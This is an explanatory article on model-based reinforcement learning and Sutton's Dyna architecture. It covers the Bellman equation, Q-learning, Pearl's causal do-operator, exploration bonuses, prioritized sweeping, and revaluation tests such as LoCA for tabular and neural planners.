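# Model-based reinforcement learning and Dyna: how planners that learn a world model reason about the consequences of actions

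## What is a model-based planner, and what would make its predictions causal?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. The program is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. Some agents learn only which actions lead to high rewards. A model-based agent also learns a model that predicts how the environment will respond to each action, and it uses those predictions to choose what to do. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learned such a model for Go, chess, shogi and a collection of Atari video games, and used it to search for good moves.

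A prediction of what an action will lead to can reflect knowledge of cause and effect, or only a record of what tends to occur together. Telling the two apart requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and the study of causation.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). A state, s, is a situation the agent can be in, and an action, a, is something it can do there. The transition model, P(s′|s,a), gives the probability of each next state s′ given the current state and action. The reward function, R(s,a), gives the immediate reward the agent can expect. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state.

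Choosing a route home from work is a small MDP. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) sets up shortest-route problems by giving the agent a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. Suppose the reward here is −1 per minute. A driver leaving the office can head for the bridge or the ring road, each 10 minutes away. From the ring road, it takes another 10 minutes to get home. The bridge is clear with probability 0.8, in which case home is another 5 minutes away. With probability 0.2 there is a jam, and the driver can either sit in it for 40 minutes or turn back and go around, which takes 20.

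What the agent tries to maximise is the return, a sum of all the rewards to come in which later ones count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99 and the only reward is 1 at the goal. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has 0.84, so discounting slightly favours shorter routes. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. For a trip that is sure to end, like the drive home, γ = 1 is fine, and the sums below use it.

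Most of the methods in this field work with Q-values. Q(s,a) is the estimated total future reward of taking action a in state s and then following some policy. For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy an equation due to the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

The left side is the value of doing a now. On the right, R(s,a) is the immediate reward. The sum runs over every state s′ that might come next and weights each by its probability, the max picks the best action a′ available there, and γ discounts the result by one step. A question about a long future thus becomes a question about one step, plus the values that hold one step later. At the jammed bridge the better action is to turn back, worth −20, so

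Q(office, bridge) = −10 + 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−20) = −18

against −20 for the ring road. The driver should try the bridge. If there were no way to turn back, the jam would cost 40 minutes, the bridge would come out at −22, and the ring road would win.

An agent that has P and R can solve the equation iteratively. It starts with any guess at the values, computes the right-hand side for every state and action, uses the results as its new guess, and repeats. When γ is below 1, each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

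### Learning with and without a model

Usually nobody hands the agent P and R. Model-free methods do without them. In Q-learning, a standard example, the agent keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after each real step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r and s′ are the reward and next state the agent has just observed, and the learning rate η sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the driver's current estimate for the bridge is −18 and she runs into a jam. The term in brackets is −10 − 20 + 18 = −12, so with η = 0.1 the estimate drops to −19.2. The rule doesn't use the transition probabilities, which affect the estimate only through how often each outcome occurs. A model-free driver can therefore learn a good habit without storing the reasons it is good.

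A model-based driver records how often the bridge jams and how long each stretch takes. If the driver hears that roadworks have raised the chance of a jam to 0.6, the driver changes that one number in the model, recalculates the value of the bridge as −24, and takes the ring road that same evening. The model-free driver needs at least two bad evenings before the entry for the bridge falls below −20.

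Learning a model is attractive mainly because the agent then needs less experience. Murphy cites model-free Atari agents that needed millions of video frames, equivalent to many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes. OpenAI's controller for a robot hand needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

An agent can plan with its model either when it has to act or beforehand. In decision-time planning, the driver stands at the office door, simulates possible journeys in the model, scores them, and takes the best. In background planning, the driver has already used imagined journeys to correct the Q-values, and at the door only has to look up which is larger. Dyna, the architecture Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, plans in the background and learns from both real and imagined journeys.

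Decision-time planning is slower than background planning when the agent has to choose an action. A full search to depth d takes time proportional to (states × actions)^d, which is about 60 million for three states, two actions and a depth of ten. Many planners therefore commit to a whole sequence of actions in advance, but this can lead to worse choices. Such a planner has to score "bridge, then drive on" without the option of turning back if there is a jam, so it gives that plan −22 and wrongly picks the ring road. In practice it would plan again after each step, which helps somewhat, but by then the driver is already on the ring road. Decision-time planning does adapt easily to a new goal. If the driver has to collect a child on the way home, the planner can keep the same model of the roads and change only the rewards, whereas the Q-values from background planning were computed for the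 old goal.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Both ways of planning depend on P(s′|s,a), and it matters what kind of fact that is. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causal reasoning, sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if someone did something. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened on a particular past occasion had the action been different. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, illustrates the upper two levels with a car. "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" is a question of intervention. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is a counterfactual question, which the driver can ask only afterwards.

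*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) uses an example from Pearl to illustrate the difference between association and intervention. A visit to the doctor is good evidence that someone is ill, but avoiding the doctor does not make anyone healthy. An agent that mistook the association for an effect would avoid the doctor to stay well. The operator do(A=a) represents an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a chapter of the book *Causality*, explains this as fixing a variable at a constant and asking how the probabilities of other variables respond. In the example, P(ill | visit) is high, but P(ill | do(visit)) equals P(ill), because sending people to the doctor regardless of how they feel does not change the share of them who are ill.

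Counterfactual questions are about a particular occasion, so knowing what an action does on average isn't enough to answer them. In an example from a University of Edinburgh lecture, a group of friends choose a bar in the Cowgate on a Friday night, find it busy, and wish they had gone to Teviot instead. The crowd in the Cowgate is evidence about that night. If the bar was full because the whole city was out, Teviot would have been full too. Answering the question therefore means using what happened to work out the circumstances, then changing the action while holding those circumstances fixed.

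### What do() means exactly

Pearl (2013), in the 1994 paper *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, begins by comparing a report that someone observed a certain barometer reading with a report that someone set the barometer to that reading. Under ordinary conditioning, both reports describe the same event, "the barometer reads x", and so lead to the same conclusion about the weather, even though only the observed reading is evidence about a coming storm.

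Pearl's remedy is to describe the world as a set of separate mechanisms. In a structural causal model, each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model omits. For the barometer this might be:

- air pressure = f₁(noise₁)
- barometer = f₂(air pressure, noise₂)
- storm = f₃(air pressure, noise₃)

The matching causal graph has arrows from each variable to those it directly affects. Here, arrows run from air pressure to the barometer and to the storm, but none runs between the barometer and the storm. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow means only that there may be one.

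The intervention do(barometer = low) replaces the second line with "barometer = low" and leaves the other two unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow that points into the barometer. The barometer does not appear in the storm's line, so the chance of a storm does not change.

The same operation works on probabilities. Before any intervention, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

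P(pressure) × P(barometer | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

The intervention deletes the middle factor, fixes the barometer at "low", and keeps the other factors. Someone who has the graph and has measured all the variables can therefore use observations alone to calculate the effect of an action that nobody has taken yet.

That calculation is unreliable when nobody has measured the air pressure. The air pressure is then a confounder, an unobserved common cause of an action (here, the position of the needle) and its apparent outcome. Confounders can cause worse errors than exaggerating an effect, as a constructed example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. A clinic has two treatments, A and B, and its patients' ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. The physicians give A to patients at 0.8 or above and B to everyone else. A patient on A recovers if their age is below 0.4, and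 a patient on B recovers only if it is below a lower threshold, say 0.3. A is therefore better for some patients and worse for none.

| | Recovery rate in the clinic's records | Recovery rate if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0% | 40% |
| Treatment B | 37.5% | 30% |

Treatment A is better, but B looks better in the records because only the oldest patients received A, and they would not have recovered on either treatment. A learner trained on these records without the patients' ages will choose B, and more records of the same kind will only increase its confidence in that choice.

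### The question for planners

A planner needs to predict what would follow if it took action a in state s, which is the interventional probability P(s′|s, do(a)). A learner that counts transitions in its data instead estimates P(s′|s,a), how often s′ followed when a was taken in s. Standard MDP notation does not distinguish the two, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that one pair of transition and reward tables describes only one of Pearl's levels, either association or intervention.

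Their example is a stockroom whose shelves are either full or empty. A hidden handling error, present on nine days in ten, reverses both the manager's ordering decision and the next day's stock level. When the shelves are empty and no order goes out, full shelves follow with probability 0.1 in the manager's records, but with probability 0.82 if an outside controller imposes the same choice. The probabilities differ because the manager orders nothing on an empty day only when the error is absent, whereas the controller's choice does not depend on the error. The example is contrived, but each set of transition probabilities defines a valid MDP, so a planner could solve the Bellman equation with either one. It would get the right answer about its own actions only with the second. Which set an agent learns depends on where its data came from and what it could observe.

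Even the right table of transition probabilities represents only one kind of intervention, the agent's own action. The operator do() applies to any variable in a causal graph. In a sports example from Schulte and Poupart, it can represent making a player shoot, moving the player away from the goal, or injuring them. The table also omits the noise terms that made one particular Friday turn out as it did, and the answer to the friends' question about Teviot depends on those terms.

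So we need to find out when these planners correctly predict what follows from taking action a, and which other causal questions we cannot use them to answer.

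## How does Dyna learn from actions it only imagines?

Dyna is easy to examine closely because, in its basic form, its world model is only a table of what followed each action the agent has tried. Richard Sutton developed it at GTE Laboratories and described two versions, Dyna-PI and Dyna-Q, in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990). He also published a summary of the results, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, which calls Dyna-PI "Dyna-AHC".

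### The ideas Sutton combined

The iterative method for solving the Bellman equation is a form of dynamic programming. Sutton noted that dynamic programming is not a learning method, because it needs a complete model from the start. It was attractive because it considers single actions rather than whole sequences. A program can therefore do a little of it at a time, without working through the enormous number of sequences possible in an uncertain world.

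Sutton credited other people with much of the idea. Paul Werbos had argued in 1987 for building AI systems that approximate dynamic programming. Several researchers had already given a reinforcement learner a world model to plan with, including Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard, David Rumelhart's group, and Sutton and Andrew Barto in work from 1981. Dyna also used existing learning rules. Dyna-AHC uses the adaptive heuristic critic, which Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published in 1983, and Dyna-Q uses Q-learning, from Chris Watkins's 1989 thesis. Dyna combined these pieces in one loop, where the agent applies the same learning rule to real steps and to steps simulated by a model it is still learning.

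### One loop for real and imagined steps

Dyna-AHC keeps two tables besides its model. One is the evaluation function, e(s), an estimate of how good each state is under the current policy. The other is the policy, stored as the strength of the agent's tendency to take each action in each state. On every pass through the loop, the program decides whether the next step will be real or hypothetical. A real step starts from the agent's current state, and a hypothetical one can start anywhere. The policy supplies an action, and then either the world or the model supplies a reward r and a next state s′. The program calculates an error:

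r + γ e(s′) − e(s)

If the error is positive, the step turned out better than expected, so the program raises e(s) and strengthens the tendency to take that action in that state. If the error is negative, the program does the reverse. It updates the model only after real steps, not imagined ones.

Dyna-Q is simpler because a single table of Q-values serves as both the evaluation function and the policy. The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* presents the usual tabular version in about a dozen lines. Here k is the number of imagined steps for each real one, and η is the learning rate.

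```
Start with a table Q(s,a) and an empty table Model(s,a)
Repeat forever:
    s ← current state
    a ← usually the action with the highest Q(s,a), sometimes a random one
    Take action a; observe the reward r and the next state s′
    Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]
    Model(s,a) ← (r, s′)
    Repeat k times:
        x ← a random state visited before
        b ← a random action taken before in x
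        (r, x′) ← Model(x,b)
        Q(x,b) ← Q(x,b) + η [ r + γ max_b′ Q(x′,b′) − Q(x,b) ]
```

The agent acts, updates Q from the real transition, and stores that transition in the model. It then draws k transitions from the model and updates Q from each of them. The two lines that update Q differ only in their variable names, and the update rule does not depend on whether a transition came from the world or the model. Without the model and the inner loop, the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning.

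Because this is background planning, "no planning intervenes between perception and action" (Sutton's 1991 overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*). The inner loop can stop at any point because each pass leaves a usable table, so an agent can imagine five steps or fifty, depending on how much time it has. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this loop as the template for many modern planners, most of which use neural networks instead of tables.

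The line that updates the model overwrites whatever the table held before. This is harmless if an action always has the same result, as in a maze, but it causes errors when results vary. In the earlier example, the driver's estimate for the bridge fell from −18 to −19.2 after one jam. The table now lists a jam as the only result of taking the bridge, so the next time the driver imagines taking it, the estimate falls to −20.3, below the ring road's −20. After twenty imagined jams it is near −29. The bridge is still the better choice, but the driver stops taking it after one real jam and, while avoiding it, will never see the evidence that would correct the table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that if the model stores an incorrect transition, planning can repeatedly reinforce the wrong value. A model can avoid this mistake by counting how often each outcome followed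 and drawing imagined outcomes in the same proportions, so that the imagined bridge jams about one time in five.

### How single steps add up to a plan

Each imagined update looks only one step ahead, and yet the result can be a good plan for reaching a goal dozens of steps away. Sutton called this relaxation planning. Its target is the Bellman equation, written here for the value of a state, with E standing for the average over what might happen next:

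e(s) "=" max_a E[ r + γ e(s′) | s, a ]

Sutton put the equals sign in quotation marks because the two sides may not be equal yet. Each update takes one state where they differ and brings them closer. This may make the two sides differ at a neighbouring state, so the program updates that state too, and continues until they agree everywhere. A conventional search has to look all the way to the goal each time, but relaxation planning only has to look one step ahead, because the value of the next state already reflects what earlier updates computed about the states beyond it.

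The arithmetic is easy to follow in a corridor of three states in a row, A, B and C, with the goal just past C. Moving right from C into the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old Q-value with r + γ max Q(s′,a′). All Q-values start at zero.

On the first trip, the agent wanders until it reaches the goal. When it moves from A to B, it looks up the value of B, which is 0, so the value of A stays at 0. The same happens at B. Only the last move changes a value, raising Q(C, right) to 1. On the second trip, the move from B leads to a state worth 1, so Q(B, right) becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third trip, Q(A, right) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each trip extends the learned values by one state, so a corridor of fifty states would take fifty trips.

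An agent with a model can do the rest of this work after the first trip. Its table holds the three moves it made. Suppose it draws the move from B. The table gives C as the next state, and C is worth 1, so Q(B, right) becomes 0.9. If it then draws the move from A, Q(A, right) becomes 0.81.

| | Q(A, right) | Q(B, right) | Q(C, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning, after trip 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No planning, after trip 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
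| No planning, after trip 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| With planning, before trip 2 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

If the agent draws A before B, the update changes nothing because the value of B is still 0. When it picks at random from the three moves, it needs six draws on average to draw B and later A. Ten draws are enough about 90% of the time.

In another 1991 paper, *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, Sutton stated the underlying guarantee that the agent's actions will eventually be optimal, however extensive a search the problem would otherwise require. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* gives the conditions for this guarantee when the program picks states and actions at random, as Dyna-Q does: the program must keep returning to every state and action, and the learning rate must shrink appropriately over time. Even then, the program reaches the best policy for the model, which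 is the best policy for the world only if the model is right. The guarantee also assumes that the problem fits in a table. For larger problems, Sutton wrote, a program must learn to generalise from examples, and the limits of that learning also limit the planner.

Dyna therefore falls between two older methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts dynamic programming, which updates all states and actions on every sweep, with reinforcement learning, which updates only the current state and action. A Dyna agent also updates one entry at a time, but its model lets it update any entry in the table.

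### The first maze

Sutton tested Dyna-AHC on a 6-by-9 grid maze with some squares blocked. The agent could move up, down, left or right, and a move into a barrier or the edge left it where it was. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and returned the agent to the start. The agent knew none of this beforehand. Sutton ran it with 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps per real step and averaged the results over 100 runs for each setting.

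All the agents shortened their route over time, but the ones that planned did so much faster. With 100 imagined steps, the agent had generally found the shortest path, 14 steps long, by its fourth trip. On the first trip, the agents with and without planning each learned only one move, the one that enters the goal. Sutton's drawings of their policies halfway through the second trip show that the agent without planning still had only that move. The agent with planning was using imagined steps to spread the value of the goal back through the squares as it walked, and by the end of that trip its policy reached almost back to the start.

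In the corridor, planning finished the learning before the second trip began. Learning takes longer in the maze because it has 188 combinations of square and action (47 open squares with four actions each), and imagining almost any of them is useless at first. An unrewarded move between two squares with zero value changes no values. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* reports results from the same kind of maze for Dyna-Q agents with 0, 5 or 50 imagined steps per real step. Each agent took about 1,700 real steps on the first trip, so the one with 50 imagined steps made about 85,000 imagined updates. None of these could have had any effect until it reached the goal, because every reward and Q-value was still zero. Imagining steps helps an agent make more use of a reward it has already found, but doesn't help it find the first one unless something else encourages it to try unexplored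 actions.

After that first trip, the agents improved at very different rates. The agent without planning took about 25 trips to get close to the best route, the agent with 5 imagined steps took about 5 trips, and the agent with 50 took 3.

These figures measure the experience that planning saves, but not the extra computation it needs. They also make planning look somewhat better than it is, because one-step Q-learning is a weak baseline in a maze. A model-free agent that passed the reward back along the whole path at the end of each trip would have learned all three corridor values on the first trip. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that stores its past transitions and learns from them again, and that comparison is also relevant to whether Dyna reasons about consequences at all.

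### When the maze changes

A model learned from experience can go out of date. Sutton ran two experiments on this problem, with 10 imagined steps per real step. The experiments compared Dyna-AHC, Dyna-Q, and Dyna-Q+, a version of Dyna-Q that adds a reward for exploring.

In the blocking experiment, the maze began with a short path to the goal. After 1,000 steps, by which time the agents had usually learned this path, Sutton closed it and opened a longer one elsewhere. He ran the agents for another 2,000 steps and averaged the results over 50 runs. Both Dyna-Q agents reliably found the new path after about 800 steps, while Dyna-AHC collected almost no more reward. The Dyna-Q agents chose their imagined actions at random, but Dyna-AHC chose them using its current policy. This probably contributed to the difference, because an agent with a strong habit of taking the old path would mostly imagine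 taking it.

In the shortcut experiment, only a long path was available at first, and all three agents learned it. After 3,000 steps, Sutton opened a shorter path and left the long one open. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, but Dyna-AHC and plain Dyna-Q kept taking the long path at the same rate as before.

The outcomes differ because the experiments put opposite errors into the model. After the blocking, the model was too optimistic. It still predicted that the old path led to the goal, so the agent tried that path, hit the barrier, and corrected the model. After the shortcut opened, the model was too pessimistic. It still included a barrier where there was now a gap, so the agent had no reason to go there, and every trip along the long route confirmed the model's predictions for that route. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* notes that the more these agents planned, the less likely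 they were to step towards the shortcut and discover it.

Random exploration does little to fix this. Suppose an agent moves at random one step in ten, and reaching the gap takes five particular moves, none of which it currently prefers. With four directions available, it has a 1 in 40 chance of making each move and about a one in a hundred million chance of making all five in a row.

### The exploration bonus

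Dyna-Q+ records how many time steps, τ, have passed since it last tried each action in each state for real. It adds a bonus to the reward that grows with the square root of that time:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + κ√τ + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The small constant κ sets how curious the agent is. Curiosity helps because the longer an action has gone untested, the more likely it is that its effects have changed and the model is wrong about them.

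For this to work, the agent also has to be able to imagine actions it has never tried, but its model has no record of what they do. Sutton therefore started the Dyna-Q agents' models with the assumption that every action, in every state, earned no reward and left the agent where it was.

On its own, that assumption discourages exploration. Suppose the corridor from before has a door in the side wall at A that the agent has never tried. According to the model, trying it wastes a step and leaves the agent at A, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, while moving right is worth 0.81. An agent that always takes the better option will never try the door, even if the goal is right behind it. With κ = 0.01, and ignoring the smaller bonuses on the moves the agent makes every trip, the bonus κ√τ exceeds the difference of 0.081 after 66 steps, and the agent tries the door. If it is locked, τ resets to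 zero and the agent returns to its route for a while. If it is open, the model gains a new transition that planning can start to use.

The imagined updates carry bonuses backwards through the table, just as they carry the reward at the goal. If an action in a distant square has gone untested for a long time, its bonus raises the value of the moves that lead to that square, and of the moves that lead to those. Dyna-Q+ can therefore plan a long trip just to check whether a barrier is still there. It reached the shortcut this way, while the agent that relies on five lucky moves in a row cannot plan such a trip.

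Dyna-Q+ also learned the first route faster than the others in both experiments, but once it knew the long path, it earned slightly less per step than it could have because it kept exploring. Sutton pointed out that it will eventually do worse than plain Dyna-Q in a world that never changes. He suggested that a further learning process might adjust κ to match how changeable the environment is. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski later gave such bonuses a firmer basis by using a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty about the world to work out how much exploring was worthwhile. They compared the resulting agent with Dyna in mazes with moveable barriers.

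The bonus corrects the agent's behaviour but adds nothing to what the model can predict. The model's table keeps the placeholder "nothing happens" for an action until the agent tries it. Experience in one square doesn't change the entries for another, so an agent that has walked through a hundred open doors will still have "nothing happens" in its table for the next. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar limit in Dyna-style planners generally. They typically generate transitions only from states the agent has visited, which can leave them poorly prepared for situations unlike those in training.

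### Choosing what to imagine

Sutton listed several limits of these first experiments. The mazes were small, the agent always knew where it was, and it chose what to imagine at random. Choosing which states and actions to imagine is now called search control, and it matters because most random choices are wasted.

In 1993, Moore and Atkeson (*Prioritized Sweeping*) and Peng and Williams (*Efficient Learning and Planning Within the Dyna Framework*) independently published a better method, known as prioritized sweeping. Peng and Williams built it into Dyna. The program keeps a queue of the table entries that most need correcting. When the value of a state changes, the program uses the model to find the actions that lead to that state, estimates how much each of their Q-values would now change, and queues those that would change noticeably, largest change first. In the corridor, the first arrival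 at the goal changes the value of C, which puts the move from B at the head of the queue. Updating B then queues the move from A. The program finishes in two updates, compared with an average of six for random draws. In larger mazes, prioritized sweeping often finds the best route five to ten times as fast as random draws.

Prioritized sweeping needs to know which states lead to a given one, which is easy to look up in a table but much harder to find in a large or continuous world. *Hill Climbing on Value Estimates for Search-control in Dyna* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed starting from a state, moving step by step towards states with higher estimated value, and then imagining transitions from the states along the way. On four standard test problems, this let the agent learn from less real experience. The benefit seemed to come specifically from the climb from low-value to high-value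 states. But *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* (2020) points out that such a search keeps returning to high-value states after their values are accurate, which can lead to a worse policy. *Frequency-based Search-control in Dyna* (2020) instead looks for states whose values are hard to learn.

A poorly chosen transition can also do harm if it comes from a part of the model that is wrong. In *Meta-Gradient Search Control* (Burega, Martin and colleagues, 2024), the agent learns where to start its imagined steps. After a round of planning, it takes one real transition and calculates how much that transition would still change the Q-values. If planning has gone well, the change should be very small, so the agent adjusts the probability of starting from each state to reduce it.

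They tested this in a T-shaped maze with a reward at one end of the crossbar, which switched to the other end every 600 trips. The model could not represent the switch, so it predicted a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability at either end. Over 30 runs, Q-learning without a model collected the least reward, and an agent that imagined from all states equally collected more. The learned strategy did better still, nearly matching one that the researchers had designed by hand using their knowledge of where the model was wrong. When the agents had to learn the model during the task, the learned strategy outperformed the hand-designed one. It had learned to avoid both ends of the crossbar, where the model was unreliable, and the stem of the T, where further updates were redundant. It put most of its imagined steps in the rest of the crossbar, where the values had to change after every switch.

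## In what sense does Dyna reason about consequences?

Psychologists use revaluation tests to tell whether an animal is acting on what it expects to happen or repeating actions that were rewarded before. They change the value of an outcome, let the animal discover the change without repeating the action that usually leads to it, and then see whether the animal still takes that action. Whether Dyna passes such a test depends on how many simulated steps it has had time to run.

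### The emptied room

Suppose an agent begins each trip at the front door of a house. It can stay outside for a reward of 7 or go into the hall. From the hall, left leads to a room where searching gives a reward of 10, and right leads to a room where searching gives 5. Walking gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor and learning rate are both 1. After enough trips, the learned values are 10 for turning left, 5 for turning right, and 10 for going in, so the agent goes in and turns left.

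The experimenter then empties the left room and puts the agent straight into it. The agent searches, finds nothing, and lowers the value of searching that room to 0. It has not been back to the hall or the front door, so any change in its choices there has to come from planning.

| | Value of turning left | Value of going in | Next trip from the front door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free learner | 10 | 10 | Goes in, turns left, gets 0 |
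| Dyna, no imagined updates | 10 | 10 | Goes in, turns left, gets 0 |
| Dyna, one suitable update | 0 | 10 | Goes in, turns right, gets 5 |
| Dyna, two suitable updates | 0 | 5 | Stays out, gets 7 |
| Decision-time planner | 0 | 5 | Stays out, gets 7 |

The first imagined update starts in the hall with the action "left". The model predicts that this leads to the left room, which is now worth 0, so turning left becomes worth 0. The second update starts at the front door. Going in leads to the hall, where the best action is now to turn right for 5, so going in becomes worth 5. The model-free learner must make the same two corrections on real trips, earning 0 on the first and 5 on the second before it learns to stay out. Dyna-Q picks a random state and then a random action, so it needs 16 draws on average to make both updates in the right order, while prioritized sweeping needs two. The decision-time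 planner in this example stores no Q-values that could go out of date.

Dyna can reasonably be said to reason here. The agent stopped turning left because the predicted result had changed, even though it had not tried the action again. The program combined two facts from different occasions, that turning left leads to the left room and that the left room is empty. Neither fact alone would have changed the choice in the hall.

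This reasoning could be called weak because the program never considers the whole chain of consequences at once. Each update handles one step and stores only a number. After the second update, the 5 stored for the front door includes no record of the empty room, and the agent makes its next choice by comparing 5 with 7. The numbers can also contradict each other between updates. In the third row of the table, the agent goes in because its stored value for going in is 10, although nothing left in the house gives a reward of more than 5.

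The agent's foresight therefore depends on how long it has had to prepare. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* found that Dyna-Q passes every kind of revaluation test if it has enough time between decisions, and fails every kind, like a model-free agent, if it has too little. The same study examined an agent that depends less on spare time because it uses a successor representation, which stores the expected visits to each later state after each action and keeps the rewards separately. In the house, turning left would become worth 0 as soon as this agent found the left room empty, with no imagining. But the stored predictions would still be based on the agent turning left in the hall, so going in would also be worth 0 instead of 5 until further updates corrected the predictions.

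### Revaluation tests for deep agents

*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) turns revaluation into a test for any reinforcement learner, including those built on neural networks. The test, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), uses an environment with two end points on opposite sides, T1 and T2. At first, reaching T1 gives a reward of 4 and reaching T2 gives 2, and the agent trains until it reliably heads for T1. Then the reward at T1 drops to 1, and the agent trains for a while in a small area around T1 that it cannot leave. Finally, the researchers start it roughly midway between T1 and T2. An agent that combines the new reward with what it already knows about the environment should head for T2 immediately. LoCA regret measures how much more training the agent needs before it does so, and a perfect score is 0.

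In a grid of 25 by 4 squares, agents were scored in training steps, with lower scores being better. An agent that learned a table of transitions and fully re-solved the Bellman equation at every step scored 0, even when it learned ten times more slowly or its states included irrelevant information. Q-learning scored about 39,500. An agent that also learned a transition table but updated only the value of its current state scored about 1,700, so a good model was not enough to score 0 without thorough planning.

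On the grid, a model that predicted five steps ahead in one jump also helped the agent learn a task from scratch faster than a one-step model did, but it did far worse on the LoCA test, with a regret of about 34,800 compared with 1,700 for the one-step model. Where an agent ends up after five steps depends on what it does along the way, so the five-step predictions reflected the agent's old behavior, which led to T1.

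The researchers then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a classic task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. MuZero's best regret was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method. MuZero benefited somewhat from its model, but its regret was still well above the ideal of 0, even though Mountain Car is much easier than the Atari games it had mastered.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test to pass or fail. To pass, an agent must act almost optimally from anywhere in the environment after seeing the change only near T1. They began with three planners that used tables and learned the original task about equally fast. The one that updated randomly chosen states with a one-step model passed. The one that updated only its current state failed,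 as did the one with a two-step model. The two that failed mostly moved back and forth instead of heading directly for either end point, and most of the time they collected nothing. They earned less than the model-free Sarsa(λ), which kept walking to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, so partly corrected values can be worse than values that are entirely out of date.

The main experiment tested two well-known neural planners on a simulated two-jointed arm, which they controlled from images. PlaNet searches its model at decision time, while DreamerV2 plans in the background by training a policy on imagined rollouts. Both failed, and to find out why, Wan and colleagues examined the rewards DreamerV2's model predicted. The model trains on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. When the buffer kept its old contents, they outweighed the new evidence and the model continued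 to overestimate the reward at T1. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the moment of the change, the model got T1 right but lost its predictions for everywhere else. This second problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on one part of a problem overwrites what it had learned about the others.

The decision-time planner did well in the house because its model was correct. PlaNet's failure shows that planning at decision time doesn't help when the model is out of date.

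Wan and colleagues did get a version of Dyna to pass the test. It planned from states it had visited and used a linear model in which learning about one state affected the predictions for only a few others. The same design with neural networks did not adapt well under any settings they tried.

### Since 2022

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first fix, which was to discard the oldest memories near each new one instead of the oldest overall. New experience around T1 then replaces old experience around T1, and the rest stays in the buffer. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural version of Dyna-Q all passed. With an ordinary large buffer, DreamerV2 still predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the target whose reward was now 1.

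In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) instead divided the model, using separate parts of the network to predict rewards in different regions. When the agent detected an unfamiliar reward, it retrained only the part for that region. It adapted faster than agents with local forgetting, and also passed harder versions of the test with noisy rewards and a slippery area around T1. The unmodified agents failed again. Neither fix has been shown to work at scale. Reaching a goal in the arm task takes only about 25 actions, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks may need better planning as well as better memory.

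The trade-off over old data persists in DreamerV3, DreamerV2's successor. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) doubled gravity for a simulated walking robot. Long after the change, an agent that kept its old experience earned a reward of about 256 per episode, while one that discarded most of it earned 459. When gravity rose by only half, the agent that discarded data earned about 716, compared with 900 for the one that kept it. The experiment covered only one task, and it measured relearning rather than revaluation because the robot could practise under the new gravity. Relearning can be slow. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a physical model car needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to a single change in how it drove.

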